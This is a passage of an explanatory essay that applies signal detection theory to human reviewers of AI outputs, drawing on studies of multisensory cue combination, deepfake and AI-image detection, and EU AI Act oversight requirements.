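# How well people catch flawed AI outputs when the warning signs are weak

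## Measuring how well a reviewer catches flaws

In human review of AI, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and can reject, correct or report it. The reviewer seldom finds a single sign that shows whether something is wrong. For example, someone checking an AI-written summary of a long contract might notice that the notice period looks a little short for this kind of agreement, that one clause number is formatted slightly differently from the others, and that one paragraph is worded more confidently than the rest. All of these turn up in good summaries too. The reviewer has perhaps a minute to approve the summary or send it back, and most summaries in the queue are fine.

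The summary is flawed if it is wrong, harmful or not what the client asked for, by a standard that someone could in principle know. A cue is any feature that is more common in flawed outputs than in sound ones, or the reverse. A weak cue separates the two only slightly when a reviewer relies on it alone. A cue's validity is how well it separates flawed outputs from sound ones, and its salience is how readily people notice it. The two can differ. For example, a spelling mistake is easy to notice but may have little to do with whether the figures are right.

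Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, which means accepting AI output they should have rejected. This requirement does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the EU's privacy authority, warns that putting a human into the process "does not inherently ensure better outcomes".

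During training, AI laboratories have people compare or grade a model's outputs and use their verdicts to shape the model, so it can learn mistakes that the judges make consistently. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives several reasons why judges might err systematically, including limited attention and moral blind spots. AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to judgments that raters are confident about, whether pooling several raters' judgments helps, and whether it helps if the raters talk first. It also asks whether extra time to reflect improves the signal enough to make up for collecting fewer judgments, and adds that an ideal judge would decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases. Answering these questions requires a measure of how well someone judges, and the obvious one, the share of correct verdicts,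 is poor.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

A review can end in four ways. The reviewer either flags a flawed output (a catch, or "hit") or lets it through (a miss), and either flags a sound output (a false alarm) or correctly lets it through. Two rates summarize these outcomes. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags.

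Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, uses the two rates to describe the person. It grew out of the work of Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century pioneer of experimental psychology, who treated sensation as a noisy measurement. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the idea with two small weights of 20 and 18 grams. Someone who lifts one in each hand many times will sometimes feel the lighter one as heavier because the sensation varies from lift to lift, not because they are guessing.

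Suspicion works the same way in the theory. Every output gives the reviewer some amount of it, flawed outputs give more on average, and both kinds vary around their averages in bell curves that overlap. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and flags whatever falls above it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and a d' of 0 is guessing. The criterion, written c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the observed rates:

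d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily, whether or not they are flawed.

Wixted gives an example of how plain accuracy can mislead. Two people study 25 faces and then see them mixed with 25 new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, for an accuracy of 84%. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old, for an accuracy of 74%. Their memories are equally good, with a d' of 2.0 for both, even though the first person is more accurate. They differ in c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the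 second, who says "old" on weaker evidence.

Two reviewers can also have the same accuracy but differ in how well they tell flawed work from sound work. Suppose one catches 98% of flaws but sends back half of the sound work, while another catches 74% and wrongly flags 26%. On an even mix of flawed and sound outputs, both are 74% accurate, but the first has a d' of 2.05 and the second only 1.29. A manager who saw only their accuracy would treat them alike. But the first reviewer needs to hear that false alarms are harmful, and the second needs more time, better tools or more knowledge of the subject.

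Research on AI assistance has mostly reported accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises this because neither measure shows whether a design has moved people's threshold of evidence. In its comparison, hypothesis-driven help, where the AI offers evidence on possible answers instead of recommending one, left thresholds close to their level without AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the distinction between sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) to overseers who see a recommendation together with a record of the steps behind it. A long and rigorous-looking record might make errors harder to spot, which would lower d'. Or it might give the overseer more to doubt, which would lower c and lead to more rejections of both good and bad work. The study found a shift in c rather than d'. Its overseers were language models, so the result can't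 be assumed to hold for people without testing, but both hypotheses remain open for any interface that shows an AI's working.

Measuring d' and c requires outputs already known to be flawed or sound. Usually an experimenter or manager slips known flaws, called planted errors, into the queue along with sound outputs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which designs work tests for people who use an AI assistant. They reason that knowing that models make things up is different from catching it in one's own work under time pressure. A test with only flawed items can't show whether a reviewer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. Wixted calls this mistake surprisingly common. Small tests can also produce perfect scores, which leave d' undefined. If a reviewer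 catches all 25 planted errors, for example, z(1.0) is infinite. The standard correction is to subtract half an item, which gives a catch rate of 24.5/25, or 0.98.

The formula for d' also assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which real data often contradict. A researcher who doubts this assumption can collect confidence ratings, plot the catch rate against the false alarm rate at each confidence level, and report the area under the curve.

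### Applying the theory to oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed judging human oversight in these terms. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if people reliably detect errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They therefore argue that anyone designing oversight should ask what affects overseers' sensitivity and response bias (another name for the criterion). They group the influences into features of the task, the system and the person, and say that each group may affect either sensitivity or response bias.

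The theory itself can sort some factors by whether they affect the criterion or sensitivity. Wixted notes that instructions, incentives and the trade-off between speed and accuracy can all move the criterion. Sensitivity should depend on what the reviewer knows and can see. A lawyer should separate good contract summaries from bad ones better than a layman does, and a screen that shows the source clause beside the summary gives the reviewer more evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists more factors, including overseers' motivation, warning modules, displays of uncertainty, the time an organisation allows and how clearly it assigns responsibility. Many of these could affect both sensitivity and the criterion. For example, a warning label on risky outputs might raise d' by giving the reviewer real information, and might also lower c by making the reviewer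 more suspicious of every output.

Gaube and colleagues also point out a limit of the approach. Error detection is only one of their three aims for oversight, along with taking over when the system fails and, most demanding, having the human and AI together do better than either does alone. Even for error detection, a reviewer with an excellent d' cannot prevent anything without the authority and the means to intervene.

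Regulators would find such measures hard to use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which would be expensive because they would have to cover the many different settings where people oversee AI.

A deeper objection is that the theory requires knowing which outputs are flawed, and people often disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, raise this as a legal problem. A reviewer can compare a system's outputs with the level of accuracy its provider documents. But the Act also expects reviewers to protect fundamental rights, and the standard for that is unclear. In hiring, for instance, it is unsettled whether the employer's reviewer must follow the provider's interpretation of fairness.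 If the provider calls a shortlist fair when men and women reach it at equal rates, but the reviewer thinks fairness means equal chances for equally qualified applicants, the same flag can be a catch by one definition and a false alarm by the other. The reviewer's d' then depends on which definition is used. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove over-reliance.

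Langer and colleagues concede that anyone who applies the theory to unfairness has to choose a standard first. The results are then relative to that standard, and the dispute over which standard to use remains. Flaws that come in degrees are easier to deal with. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lets an item belong partly to several of the four outcomes. If an output is flawed to degree 0.6 and a reviewer flags it with strength 0.4, it could count as 0.4 of a catch, 0.2 of a miss and 0.4 of a correct pass. This method can score a half-wrong summary, but it can't settle a disagreement about whether the summary is wrong. AISI assumes that outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even when nobody can discern it immediately. This seems a fair assumption for code that either runs or fails, but a much weaker one for fairness.

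### Three weak cues

Where the standard is clear, the theory also gives an upper limit on how well a reviewer could detect flaws by combining several weak cues. In the contract summary example, we assume that each of the three cues has a d' of 0.8 and that the cues are independent, meaning that among flawed summaries, and among sound ones, the strength of one cue does not help predict the strength of the others. A reviewer who uses only one cue, with a neutral criterion, catches 66% of flawed summaries and wrongly flags 34% of sound ones.

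A reviewer might naturally flag a summary when any of the three cues exceeds its threshold. The chance that all three cues stay below their thresholds for a flawed summary is 0.34³, or about 4%, so the reviewer catches 96% of flawed summaries. For a sound summary, the chance is 0.66³, or about 28%, so the reviewer wrongly flags the other 72%. Those two rates give a d' of 1.16. Stricter thresholds do not help. If each cue alone exceeds its threshold on just 5% of sound summaries, the reviewer catches 49% of flawed summaries and wrongly flags 14% of sound ones, for a d' of about 1.03.

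In the best method, the reviewer adds up how bad each cue looks, without first reducing each to a yes or no, and compares the total with a single threshold. The average total is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 higher for flawed summaries than for sound ones, but its standard deviation grows only to √3, about 1.73, because independent errors partly cancel. The combined d' is therefore 2.4 / 1.73 = 1.39. For independent cues in general, it is the square root of the sum of the squared d' values, √(Σd'²).

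| How the reviewer uses the cues | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cue only | 66% | 34% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Flag if any cue passes its neutral threshold | 96% | 72% | 1.16 | −1.16 |
| Flag if at least two pass | 73% | 27% | 1.20 | 0 |
| Flag only if all three pass | 28% | 4% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Add up the evidence, neutral criterion | 76% | 24% | 1.39 | 0 |
| The same, with cues that correlate at 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.98 | 0 |

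Adding up the cues is this simple only because they are equally good. Otherwise the reviewer should weight each cue in proportion to its d'. For independent cues with d' values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, these weights give a combined d' of 1.37, while equal weights give 1.21. A reviewer who uses only the weakest cue, perhaps because it is the most salient, has a d' of 0.3. Experimenters have used laboratory displays and deepfake videos to test how close people come to the optimum.

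Independence is the generous assumption here. An AI system that has misread a contract may get the notice period and the clause number wrong for the same reason, and a reviewer in a suspicious mood may see every cue as slightly worse than it is. For n equally good cues, each with sensitivity d, that correlate at ρ among flawed outputs and among sound ones, the best possible result is

d'² = n·d² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

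Three cues that each have a d' of 0.8, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, give a combined d' of 0.98, not much better than one cue alone. More cues of the same kind would hardly help, because d' cannot exceed 1.13 at that correlation, however many cues there are.

The same arithmetic applies to AISI's questions about pooling and confidence. If three reviewers, each with a d' of 0.8 and independent errors, take the place of the three cues, a majority vote gives the group a d' of 1.20. Averaging their reports of how suspicious they are can raise this to 1.39, if their stated confidence tracks the evidence. If the reviewers share a blind spot, their errors correlate and the gain shrinks towards zero, which is why systematic error worries AISI more than scattered individual mistakes.

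### Rare flaws and unequal costs

Prevalence, the share of reviewed outputs that are flawed, has no effect on d' in the theory. It has a large effect on where the reviewer ought to draw the line. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* sets out the standard calculation for people who work alongside automated detectors: the ResQu model (2018) derives the best criterion from the prevalence, the sensitivity and the ratio of costs and benefits. Leaving aside any separate reward for right answers, the calculation is

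β = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

c = ln β / d'

Here β is the number of times likelier the evidence must be under "flawed" than under "sound" before a flag is worth raising.

Suppose 2% of summaries are flawed, both kinds of error are equally bad, and a reviewer combines three independent cues perfectly, giving a d' of 1.39. The optimal β is then 98/2, or 49, and c is 2.81, which is a very strict criterion. Out of 10,000 summaries, 200 are flawed, and this reviewer catches three or four of them, under 2%, while raising about two false alarms. The reviewer is right on 98% of the summaries, but so is somebody who approves everything unread. With evidence this weak and flaws this rare, minimising the number of errors means hardly ever flagging anything. Experiments on the search for abnormal cells have measured how far people's criteria actually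 move when targets are rare.

Flagging too freely does harm when wrongly rejecting a correct answer is as bad as missing an error. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctors' mistakes are independent of the tool's, a doctor who overrides the tool at every disagreement catches 80% of its errors and spoils 20% of its correct answers. This is a respectable d' of 1.68, but it lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 80%. If the same doctor overrode the tool only when very sure, at the optimal c of 1.31, accuracy would rise to about 92%.

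Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm, though. A missed flaw in a contract may lead to a lawsuit, while a false alarm may take ten minutes of a colleague's time. Suppose a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio exactly cancels the rarity of flaws, so β falls to 1 and the best criterion is neutral. The perfect combiner should now catch about 76% of the flaws, or 151 of the 200, and raise about 2,390 false alarms. About 6% of its flags mark real flaws. The total harm from errors equals that of about 4,790 false alarms, compared with 9,800 for approving everything, even though the reviewer's accuracy has dropped from 98% to 76%.

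A reviewing habit with an acceptable d' can still lead to a high total penalty for misses and false alarms. The reviewer who flags a summary whenever any cue passes its neutral threshold would catch 192 of the 200 flaws but raise about 7,040 false alarms, for a total penalty of roughly 7,440. A reviewer who looked at just one cue, with a lower d' but a neutral criterion, would have a total of about 6,750. Better sensitivity helps, but even with a d' of 2.0 and the same penalties, a reviewer would catch 84% of the flaws and about nine in ten flags would still be false.

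## Combining several cues in laboratory displays and deepfake videos

The best way to use several weak cues is to add up the evidence and give the better cues more weight. People come close to this when they judge the size of an object they can both see and touch. They seem to do worse with panels of many readings and in deliberate judgments such as choosing students. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. They allow a test on more natural material because a viewer can use the picture, the voice and the words.

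### Sight, touch and gauges

Ernst (2006) gives two advantages of learning about the same property through two senses. One sense can stand in when the other is unavailable or degraded, and an estimate that uses both can be more reliable than an estimate from either alone.

In 2002, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much people gain from combining sight and touch. Observers compared two raised ridges, presented one after the other, and chose the taller. They saw each ridge, about 55 millimetres tall, through stereo glasses and felt it with finger and thumb. The researchers could add noise to the picture, and could make a ridge look up to 6 millimetres taller or shorter than it felt.

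They began with each sense alone. By touch, observers needed a height difference of about 8.5% to pick out the taller ridge 84% of the time. By sight they needed 4% with a clear picture and 20% with the noisiest one. The optimal rule weights each sense by its reliability, which is one divided by the variance (σ²) of its estimates:

weight of sight = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

With these thresholds, sight should get about 82% of the weight when the picture is clear and about 15% when it is noisiest. The observers' judgments followed this prediction closely. When the seen and felt heights differed, observers perceived a height near the seen one if the picture was clear, and nearer the felt one as the noise increased. Their precision also improved about as much as the rule predicts. When sight and touch are equally precise, for example, the threshold should fall from 8.5% to 6.0%.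 The noise level varied at random between trials, so observers must have set the weights within the one second they had with each ridge.

This is the same rule as weighting cues by d'. The weights are proportional to d' when the cues are in units of standard deviations, and to 1/σ² when they are raw measurements of the same quantity.

The conditions were favourable, though. The two heights never differed by more than 11%, and the researchers thought people might ignore one sense if the difference were larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) also point out that in experiments with nearly optimal results, the signals from sight and touch came from the same place, so it was natural to treat them as two measurements of one thing.

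A reviewer's screen is more like a control panel, with many readings of unequal quality. *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, a doctoral thesis that the psychologist Robert Sorkin supervised at Purdue University, covers this case. Observers saw three, six, nine or fifteen display elements and had to detect a signal. Some elements were more diagnostic than others because their average readings with and without a signal differed more. Observers gave these more weight only when there were three elements, and even then the extra weight was small compared with the optimum. With more elements, they weighted all of them equally.

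The loss from weighting all elements equally depends on how much they differ in reliability. Suppose a panel has nine independent gauges, three with a d' of 1.0 and six with a d' of 0.3. The best weights give a combined d' of 1.88, and equal weights give 1.60. An observer who looked at only the three good gauges would reach 1.73. So a designer who knows which gauges are reliable could help by making them brighter, even if observers then ignored the others. If the designer brightened the six poor gauges instead, an observer who looked only at those would have a d' of 0.73.

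Coury (1992) summarises earlier research on display layout, in which displays that merged several readings into one object worked better when the readings combined into a useful pattern, while separate displays worked better when people had to attend to a single reading. Designers of review screens therefore need to know which kind of flaw reviewers are looking for. A single merged "risk" display might help reviewers catch a summary that is slightly off in many ways, but it could hide one wrong date.

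### Deliberate judgment

People combine sight and touch without effort, but a person reviewing a contract summary has to reason about the notice period, the clause number and the tone. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described such judgments with his lens model, which places the truth on one side of a lens, the judgment on the other, and the cues between them. Each cue relates to the truth more or less strongly (its validity), and the judge relies on it more or less heavily. Good judgment requires relying on each cue in proportion to its validity.

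Later researchers put this into an equation. If the judge does nothing except weigh the cues and add them up, with some inconsistency, then

achievement = G × R_e × R_s

Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, so it reflects how good the cues are. R_s is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgments, so it reflects the judge's consistency. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it reflects whether the judge weights the cues correctly.

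The equation separates wrong weights from inconsistency, which can't be told apart from achievement alone. Suppose the cues allow a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, and an expert's weights are almost perfect, with G at 0.95. The expert may still be inconsistent, perhaps because of tiredness, or may treat the same notice period as alarming in the morning and normal in the afternoon. If R_s is 0.7 as a result, achievement is only 0.53. Teaching the expert which cues matter would hardly help, because the weights are already nearly right.

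In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even a formula with equal weights often predicts better than expert judgment. In one of his examples, a university admissions committee's ratings of applicants for graduate study correlated 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the students. An equally weighted sum of a few facts about each applicant, such as test scores and undergraduate grades, correlated 0.48. Both figures cover only people who got in, which probably makes them lower than they would be for all applicants, but the comparison still favours the sum.

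Equal weights do well because they are applied consistently and because moderately wrong weights reduce accuracy only slightly. For three independent cues with d' values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, an equally weighted sum correlates 0.88 with the best weighted sum. With R_e at 0.8 and perfect consistency, it achieves 0.70, compared with the expert's 0.53. Equal weights also don't have to be estimated from past cases, and such estimates can be badly wrong when there are few cases. On this view, it was reasonable for the observers at Purdue to weight fifteen elements equally.

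Dawes thought people are good at choosing which cues to look at and knowing in which direction each one points, but bad at combining them. Giving the cues equal weight therefore depends on choosing them well. Three independent cues with a d' of 0.8 each give a combined d' of 1.39 when added up. Adding three worthless cues with the same weight lowers it to 0.98. A screen full of irrelevant but eye-catching details can therefore impair the judgment of even a reviewer who adds everything up consistently.

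Perception may do better than deliberation because sight and touch both measure height, so the brain can average them directly, whereas an odd notice period and an overconfident tone have no common unit. This is a more likely explanation than the task being visual, because reading a panel is also a visual task, and observers at Purdue still failed to use the differences between elements once there were many of them. The reliability of sight and touch is also easier to judge. A noisy picture produces a vague impression of height, and that vagueness could reduce the weight of sight without any learning. A clause number in an odd format doesn't look vague, and a reviewer can discover that it is a poor cue only by finding out later which summaries were wrong. People have also handled objects they can see all their lives, with immediate feedback, while reviewers of AI output may never learn what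 they missed.

### Political speeches as text, sound and video

Deepfake experiments test whether people recognise AI-made media, which is only a stand-in for finding a flaw. A reviewer of a contract summary knows that an AI wrote it and checks whether it is wrong, while someone judging a suspected deepfake has to decide whether it is AI-made. These are different questions, because an AI-made picture may have no flaw and a genuine recording may contain a lie. Deepfakes are still useful here because experimenters know which clips are fake and can remove the picture or the sound to see how it affected people's judgments.

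People's accuracy depends heavily on which fakes they see. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, review earlier studies in which accuracy on videos ranged from 58% to 89%, and one in which it was 71% for "easy" fakes and 25% for "very difficult" ones. Scores from old experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well people would detect current fakes. Comparisons between picture, sound and text versions of the same speeches should remain useful for longer.

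For *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues gave 501 people 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden in 2021. Half the speeches were fake, with actors imitating the voices. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, a silent video, an audio clip or a video with sound, and the clips came with or without subtitles. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. They correctly judged 57% of transcripts, 64% of silent videos without subtitles, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound.

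If we assume a neutral criterion, d' is twice z(accuracy), which gives 0.72 for silent video and 1.76 for audio. If the two cues were independent, a person who combined them perfectly would have a d' of √(0.72² + 1.76²), or 1.90, and be right 83% of the time. The participants did better, with a d' of 2.16.

In 2023 Groh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,006 people and harder fakes, whose voices came from a speech-synthesis program. Some participants saw 4 fakes among 20 speeches and others saw 16. They didn't learn until the end how many there were or whether their answers were right. The preprint of the study, which Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) later updated with these experiments, gives separate results for real and fake speeches, so we can calculate d' without assuming a neutral criterion. The silent videos had subtitles this time, so they contained the same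 words as the audio clips. When predicting the result for video with sound, we therefore subtract the squared d' of the transcript so that the words count only once.

| What participants got | d', 2021 | d', 2023, 20% fakes | d', 2023, 80% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Silent video | 0.72 | – | – |
| Silent video with subtitles | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Audio | 1.76 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
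| Video with sound | 2.16 | 1.52 | 1.43 |
| Prediction for video with sound, if picture and sound are independent | 1.90 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

In all three groups, people did better with picture and sound together than predicted for independent cues, probably because a video with sound contains a cue that neither has alone, which is whether the lips fit the voice. This extra cue would raise the best possible performance above the prediction. The experiments did not measure that limit, so people could still be using the evidence badly. The calculation is also rough, because each d' pools many people and many speeches of different difficulty, which tends to lower it, perhaps not equally in every row. Still, the gains are large enough that the second source of evidence is unlikely to merely distract people.

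Mismatches also seem to matter outside video. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, asked 785 people to tell AI-made posts from human ones. Their d' was 0.87 for text-only social media posts and 2.83 for posts with text and a picture. If text and picture were independent, the picture alone would need a d' of about 2.7 to explain the improvement. Participants often gave a mismatch between text and picture as their reason for suspecting AI, which suggests that some of the gain came from comparing the two. The average d' of 1.64 corresponds to being right about 79% of the time with a neutral criterion, although Shen and colleagues describe it as slightly better than guessing.

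A second source of evidence can also mislead. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues took real footage of the two presidents and either kept the original voice or replaced it with an actor's. They asked 206 people whether the voice was real. Because the footage was always genuine, the only evidence it gave about the voice was how well the two matched. With sound alone, people caught 85% of the actors' voices and wrongly flagged 24% of the real ones. With the footage, they caught 75% and wrongly flagged 16%. Their d' hardly changed (1.72 and 1.68), but c rose from −0.17 to 0.17, so the footage made people more willing to believe any voice. A neat layout might also make people more willing to believe the figures in an AI-written report, though this experiment didn't test that.

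All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. Groh and colleagues also asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech, and counted how often the answers expressed suspicion. People expressed suspicion about 32% of deepfake videos with sound and 6% of real ones, for a d' of 1.10 and a c of 1.01. People who were asked directly in the 2023 experiment caught 72% to 81% of such fakes. Someone who doesn't mention a suspicion may still have one, so the two d' values are not strictly comparable. But the very high criterion suggests that a reviewer whose main task is something else, such as replying to a client, will miss many flaws that the same person could spot if asked to look for them.

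Warnings did not clearly fix this. Some of the 200 saw an obvious deepfake at the start, in which a man's face and glasses visibly transform. Afterwards, suspicion was 7.4 percentage points higher for fakes (p = 0.057) and 6.3 points higher for real speeches. The example seems to have made people more willing to call any speech fake, rather than better at telling fakes from real speeches. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found that examples also helped only slightly with voices alone. Their 529 listeners caught 73% of speech deepfakes.

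### The cues that viewers report

The political speech experiments vary what people can see and hear, but don't record which details they relied on. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 participants aged 21 to 40 each judged two real and two fake videos of public figures, drawn from a set of 20. After each video, they rated their confidence on a five-point scale and ticked the cues they had used. The list had three visual cues (appearance, environment and production quality), three audio cues (voice, language and sound quality) and three kinds of knowledge (outside sources, prior knowledge and intuition).

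Participants caught 282 of the 390 deepfakes they saw and wrongly flagged 82 of the 390 real videos. This gives a sensitivity (d') of 1.40 and a response bias (c) of 0.11, so they leaned slightly towards judging videos to be real. Their confidence averaged about 3.6 out of 5 for both kinds of video, although they correctly judged 79% of the real videos and only 72% of the fakes.

Chen and Goh conclude that people are worse calibrated on deepfakes than on real videos, but their pooled data show little sign of a difference. They sorted judgments by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. When they calculated this separately for each person, from two videos of each kind, the average error was 0.32 for deepfakes and 0.24 for real videos. With this method, someone who is 80% sure both times and right both times gets an error of 0.2, even if people who are 80% sure are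 right exactly 80% of the time. When Chen and Goh pooled all the judgments, the errors were 0.14 for deepfakes and 0.13 for real videos.

Their other main finding is that using several types of cue helped people recognise real videos but not deepfakes. Signal detection theory suggests a different reading:

| Types of cue ticked | Deepfakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
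| One | 82% of 17 | 38% of 29 | 1.22 | −0.30 |
| Two | 81% of 58 | 25% of 61 | 1.55 | −0.10 |
| Visual, audio and knowledge | 71% of 312 | 18% of 294 | 1.47 | 0.18 |

Chance could easily produce the differences in d' with groups this small. The pattern in c is clearer. People who ticked more types of cue were more inclined to call a video real, which raises accuracy on real videos and lowers it on fakes.

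The ticks may also result from the verdict rather than cause it. Someone who notices a warped mouth might tick "appearance" and stop, while someone who finds nothing wrong might tick everything that seemed fine. The results from the smallest groups are consistent with this. People who ticked only visual cues flagged all 6 of the fakes they saw as fake, but also 7 of the 8 real videos. Those who ticked visual and knowledge cues caught 95% of 39 fakes, but also flagged half of 18 real videos. To find out which combinations help, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people the cues to use.

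We also can't tell from the study which single cues mislead people. Chen and Goh report an "accuracy" for each cue, such as 84% for visual appearance on deepfakes and 48% for production quality. But all 18 figures equal the number of judgments for which people ticked the cue, divided by 390. So the 84% means that people ticked appearance in 84% of their judgments of deepfakes, whether or not those judgments were right. The paper's advice about which cues to trust rests largely on these figures. Calibration error is a separate measure, and for deepfakes it is highest (0.19) for production quality and sound quality. But most people ticked several cues at once, so we can't attribute the error to any one of them.

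Participants ticked intuition as a cue for 70% of deepfakes and 59% of real videos, and voice for 69% of deepfakes and 81% of real ones. Chen and Goh also searched for sets of cues that often went with correct answers. For deepfakes, they highlighted appearance, voice and intuition, which were also the three cues that people ticked most. A set could qualify with 60% correct answers, below the 72% that participants achieved on deepfakes overall.

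### How a group reaches a verdict

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures, videos and audio clips and debate whether AI made them. Some posters know the answer and are testing the others. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score for how strongly the commenters lean towards "AI", along with the true answer if the poster has supplied it. Elmas (2026) analysed 285 posts that had both a score and a true answer in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*.

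The community judged 72% of the items correctly. It caught 95 of 119 AI-made items and wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real ones, for a d' of 1.27 and a c of −0.20. Unlike Chen and Goh's participants, the forum's members lean towards calling items fake, perhaps because they visit it to look for fakes. The posts are not a representative sample of online media, because posters choose items they expect to be difficult and only 37% of posters who claimed to know the answer had a label published.

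Individual commenters who explained their verdicts were right 66% of the time. Their d' is roughly 0.9, calculated from Elmas's rounded figures, so the "cannot" in the title is too strong. A majority vote among these commenters did not improve accuracy overall (64%). The majority was right on 85% of posts with at least four such comments, but there were only 27 of these posts and they may have been easier. On the 20 posts with exactly three, the majority was right 45% of the time, and 9 of its 11 mistakes were real items that it called AI, which suggests a shared suspicion that voting cannot cancel out as it does independent errors.

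The forum requires people who call something AI to explain why. Elmas used language models to classify 10,745 of the comments that gave a reason. About 70% pointed to something perceptible, such as odd hands, lighting or background objects. About 21% relied on whether the scene was plausible, and 4% claimed expertise in the subject, for example as a nurse or a horse owner. Only 3.9% mentioned that someone had traced the item to its source, for instance with a reverse image search.

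Provenance appeared much more often in the bot's short summaries of whole discussions (20.6% of them). Elmas infers that a group works as a filter, because one person finds the original photograph and that settles the question for everyone. This is plausible. If so, the group does well because one member found a strong cue, rather than because the group added up weak ones. In the contract example, the equivalent would be opening the contract and reading the notice clause.

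The evidence for the filter is indirect, though. Elmas counts how often people cite each cue and which verdict they reach, but does not measure how often each cue leads to the right answer. A language model wrote the summaries and may favour decisive-sounding evidence, and nearly all of them cover posts where nobody supplied an answer. The forum forbids revealing the answer in the test posts, which discourages people from sharing sources there. Commenters can also read each other's arguments, so a confident but mistaken claim about a source could settle a discussion as easily as a correct one.

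Over the year of the study, the odds that the community would wrongly flag a real item rose by about 16% a month. The odds that it would catch an AI-made item seem to have risen at a similar rate, though that trend was less certain (p = 0.056), and overall accuracy did not change significantly. In signal detection terms, this looks like a falling criterion with little change in d'. The community may have become more suspicious because AI-made media were more common or more realistic, or because the posts changed. A year of practice and shared tips did not noticeably improve its ability to tell real items from AI-made ones.

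## Spotting AI-made images in one second or twenty

A reviewer with a long queue may give each output only a few seconds. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of haste by randomly varying how long people could look at a picture before deciding whether it was a photograph or AI-made. They collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 visitors to a public website. The task is again only a stand-in for reviewing, but a fairly close one, because people often recognise an AI-made picture by finding a mistake in it, such as a hand with six fingers.

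### The images and their flaws

The team gathered 149 real photographs of people, checked where each came from, and used three generators (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion) to make pictures of similar scenes. They kept 450 of the more than 3,000 generated pictures, choosing ones that did not look AI-made at first glance. They also excluded from the analysis 68 AI pictures and 4 photographs that people judged correctly more than 90% of the time, so the results describe fairly hard pictures.

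Kamali and colleagues sort the flaws, which they call artifacts, into five kinds:

- Anatomical: missing fingers, an overlong neck, two bodies that merge.
- Stylistic: waxy skin, lighting like a film still, or parts that look pasted together.
- Functional: things that could not work or make no sense, such as slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that runs into a jacket, or garbled text.
- Physical: shadows that point in different directions, or a reflection that doesn't match the person in front of the mirror.
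- Sociocultural: unlikely scenes, such as swimsuits at a funeral, or a uniform with the flag in the wrong place.

### What extra seconds add

After a visitor's first five pictures, the site randomly allowed 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or unlimited time, for each later picture. Visitors knew the limit before they pressed a button to reveal the picture. Accuracy on real photographs levelled off at about 77% after five seconds, so the last two rows of the table below use that figure.

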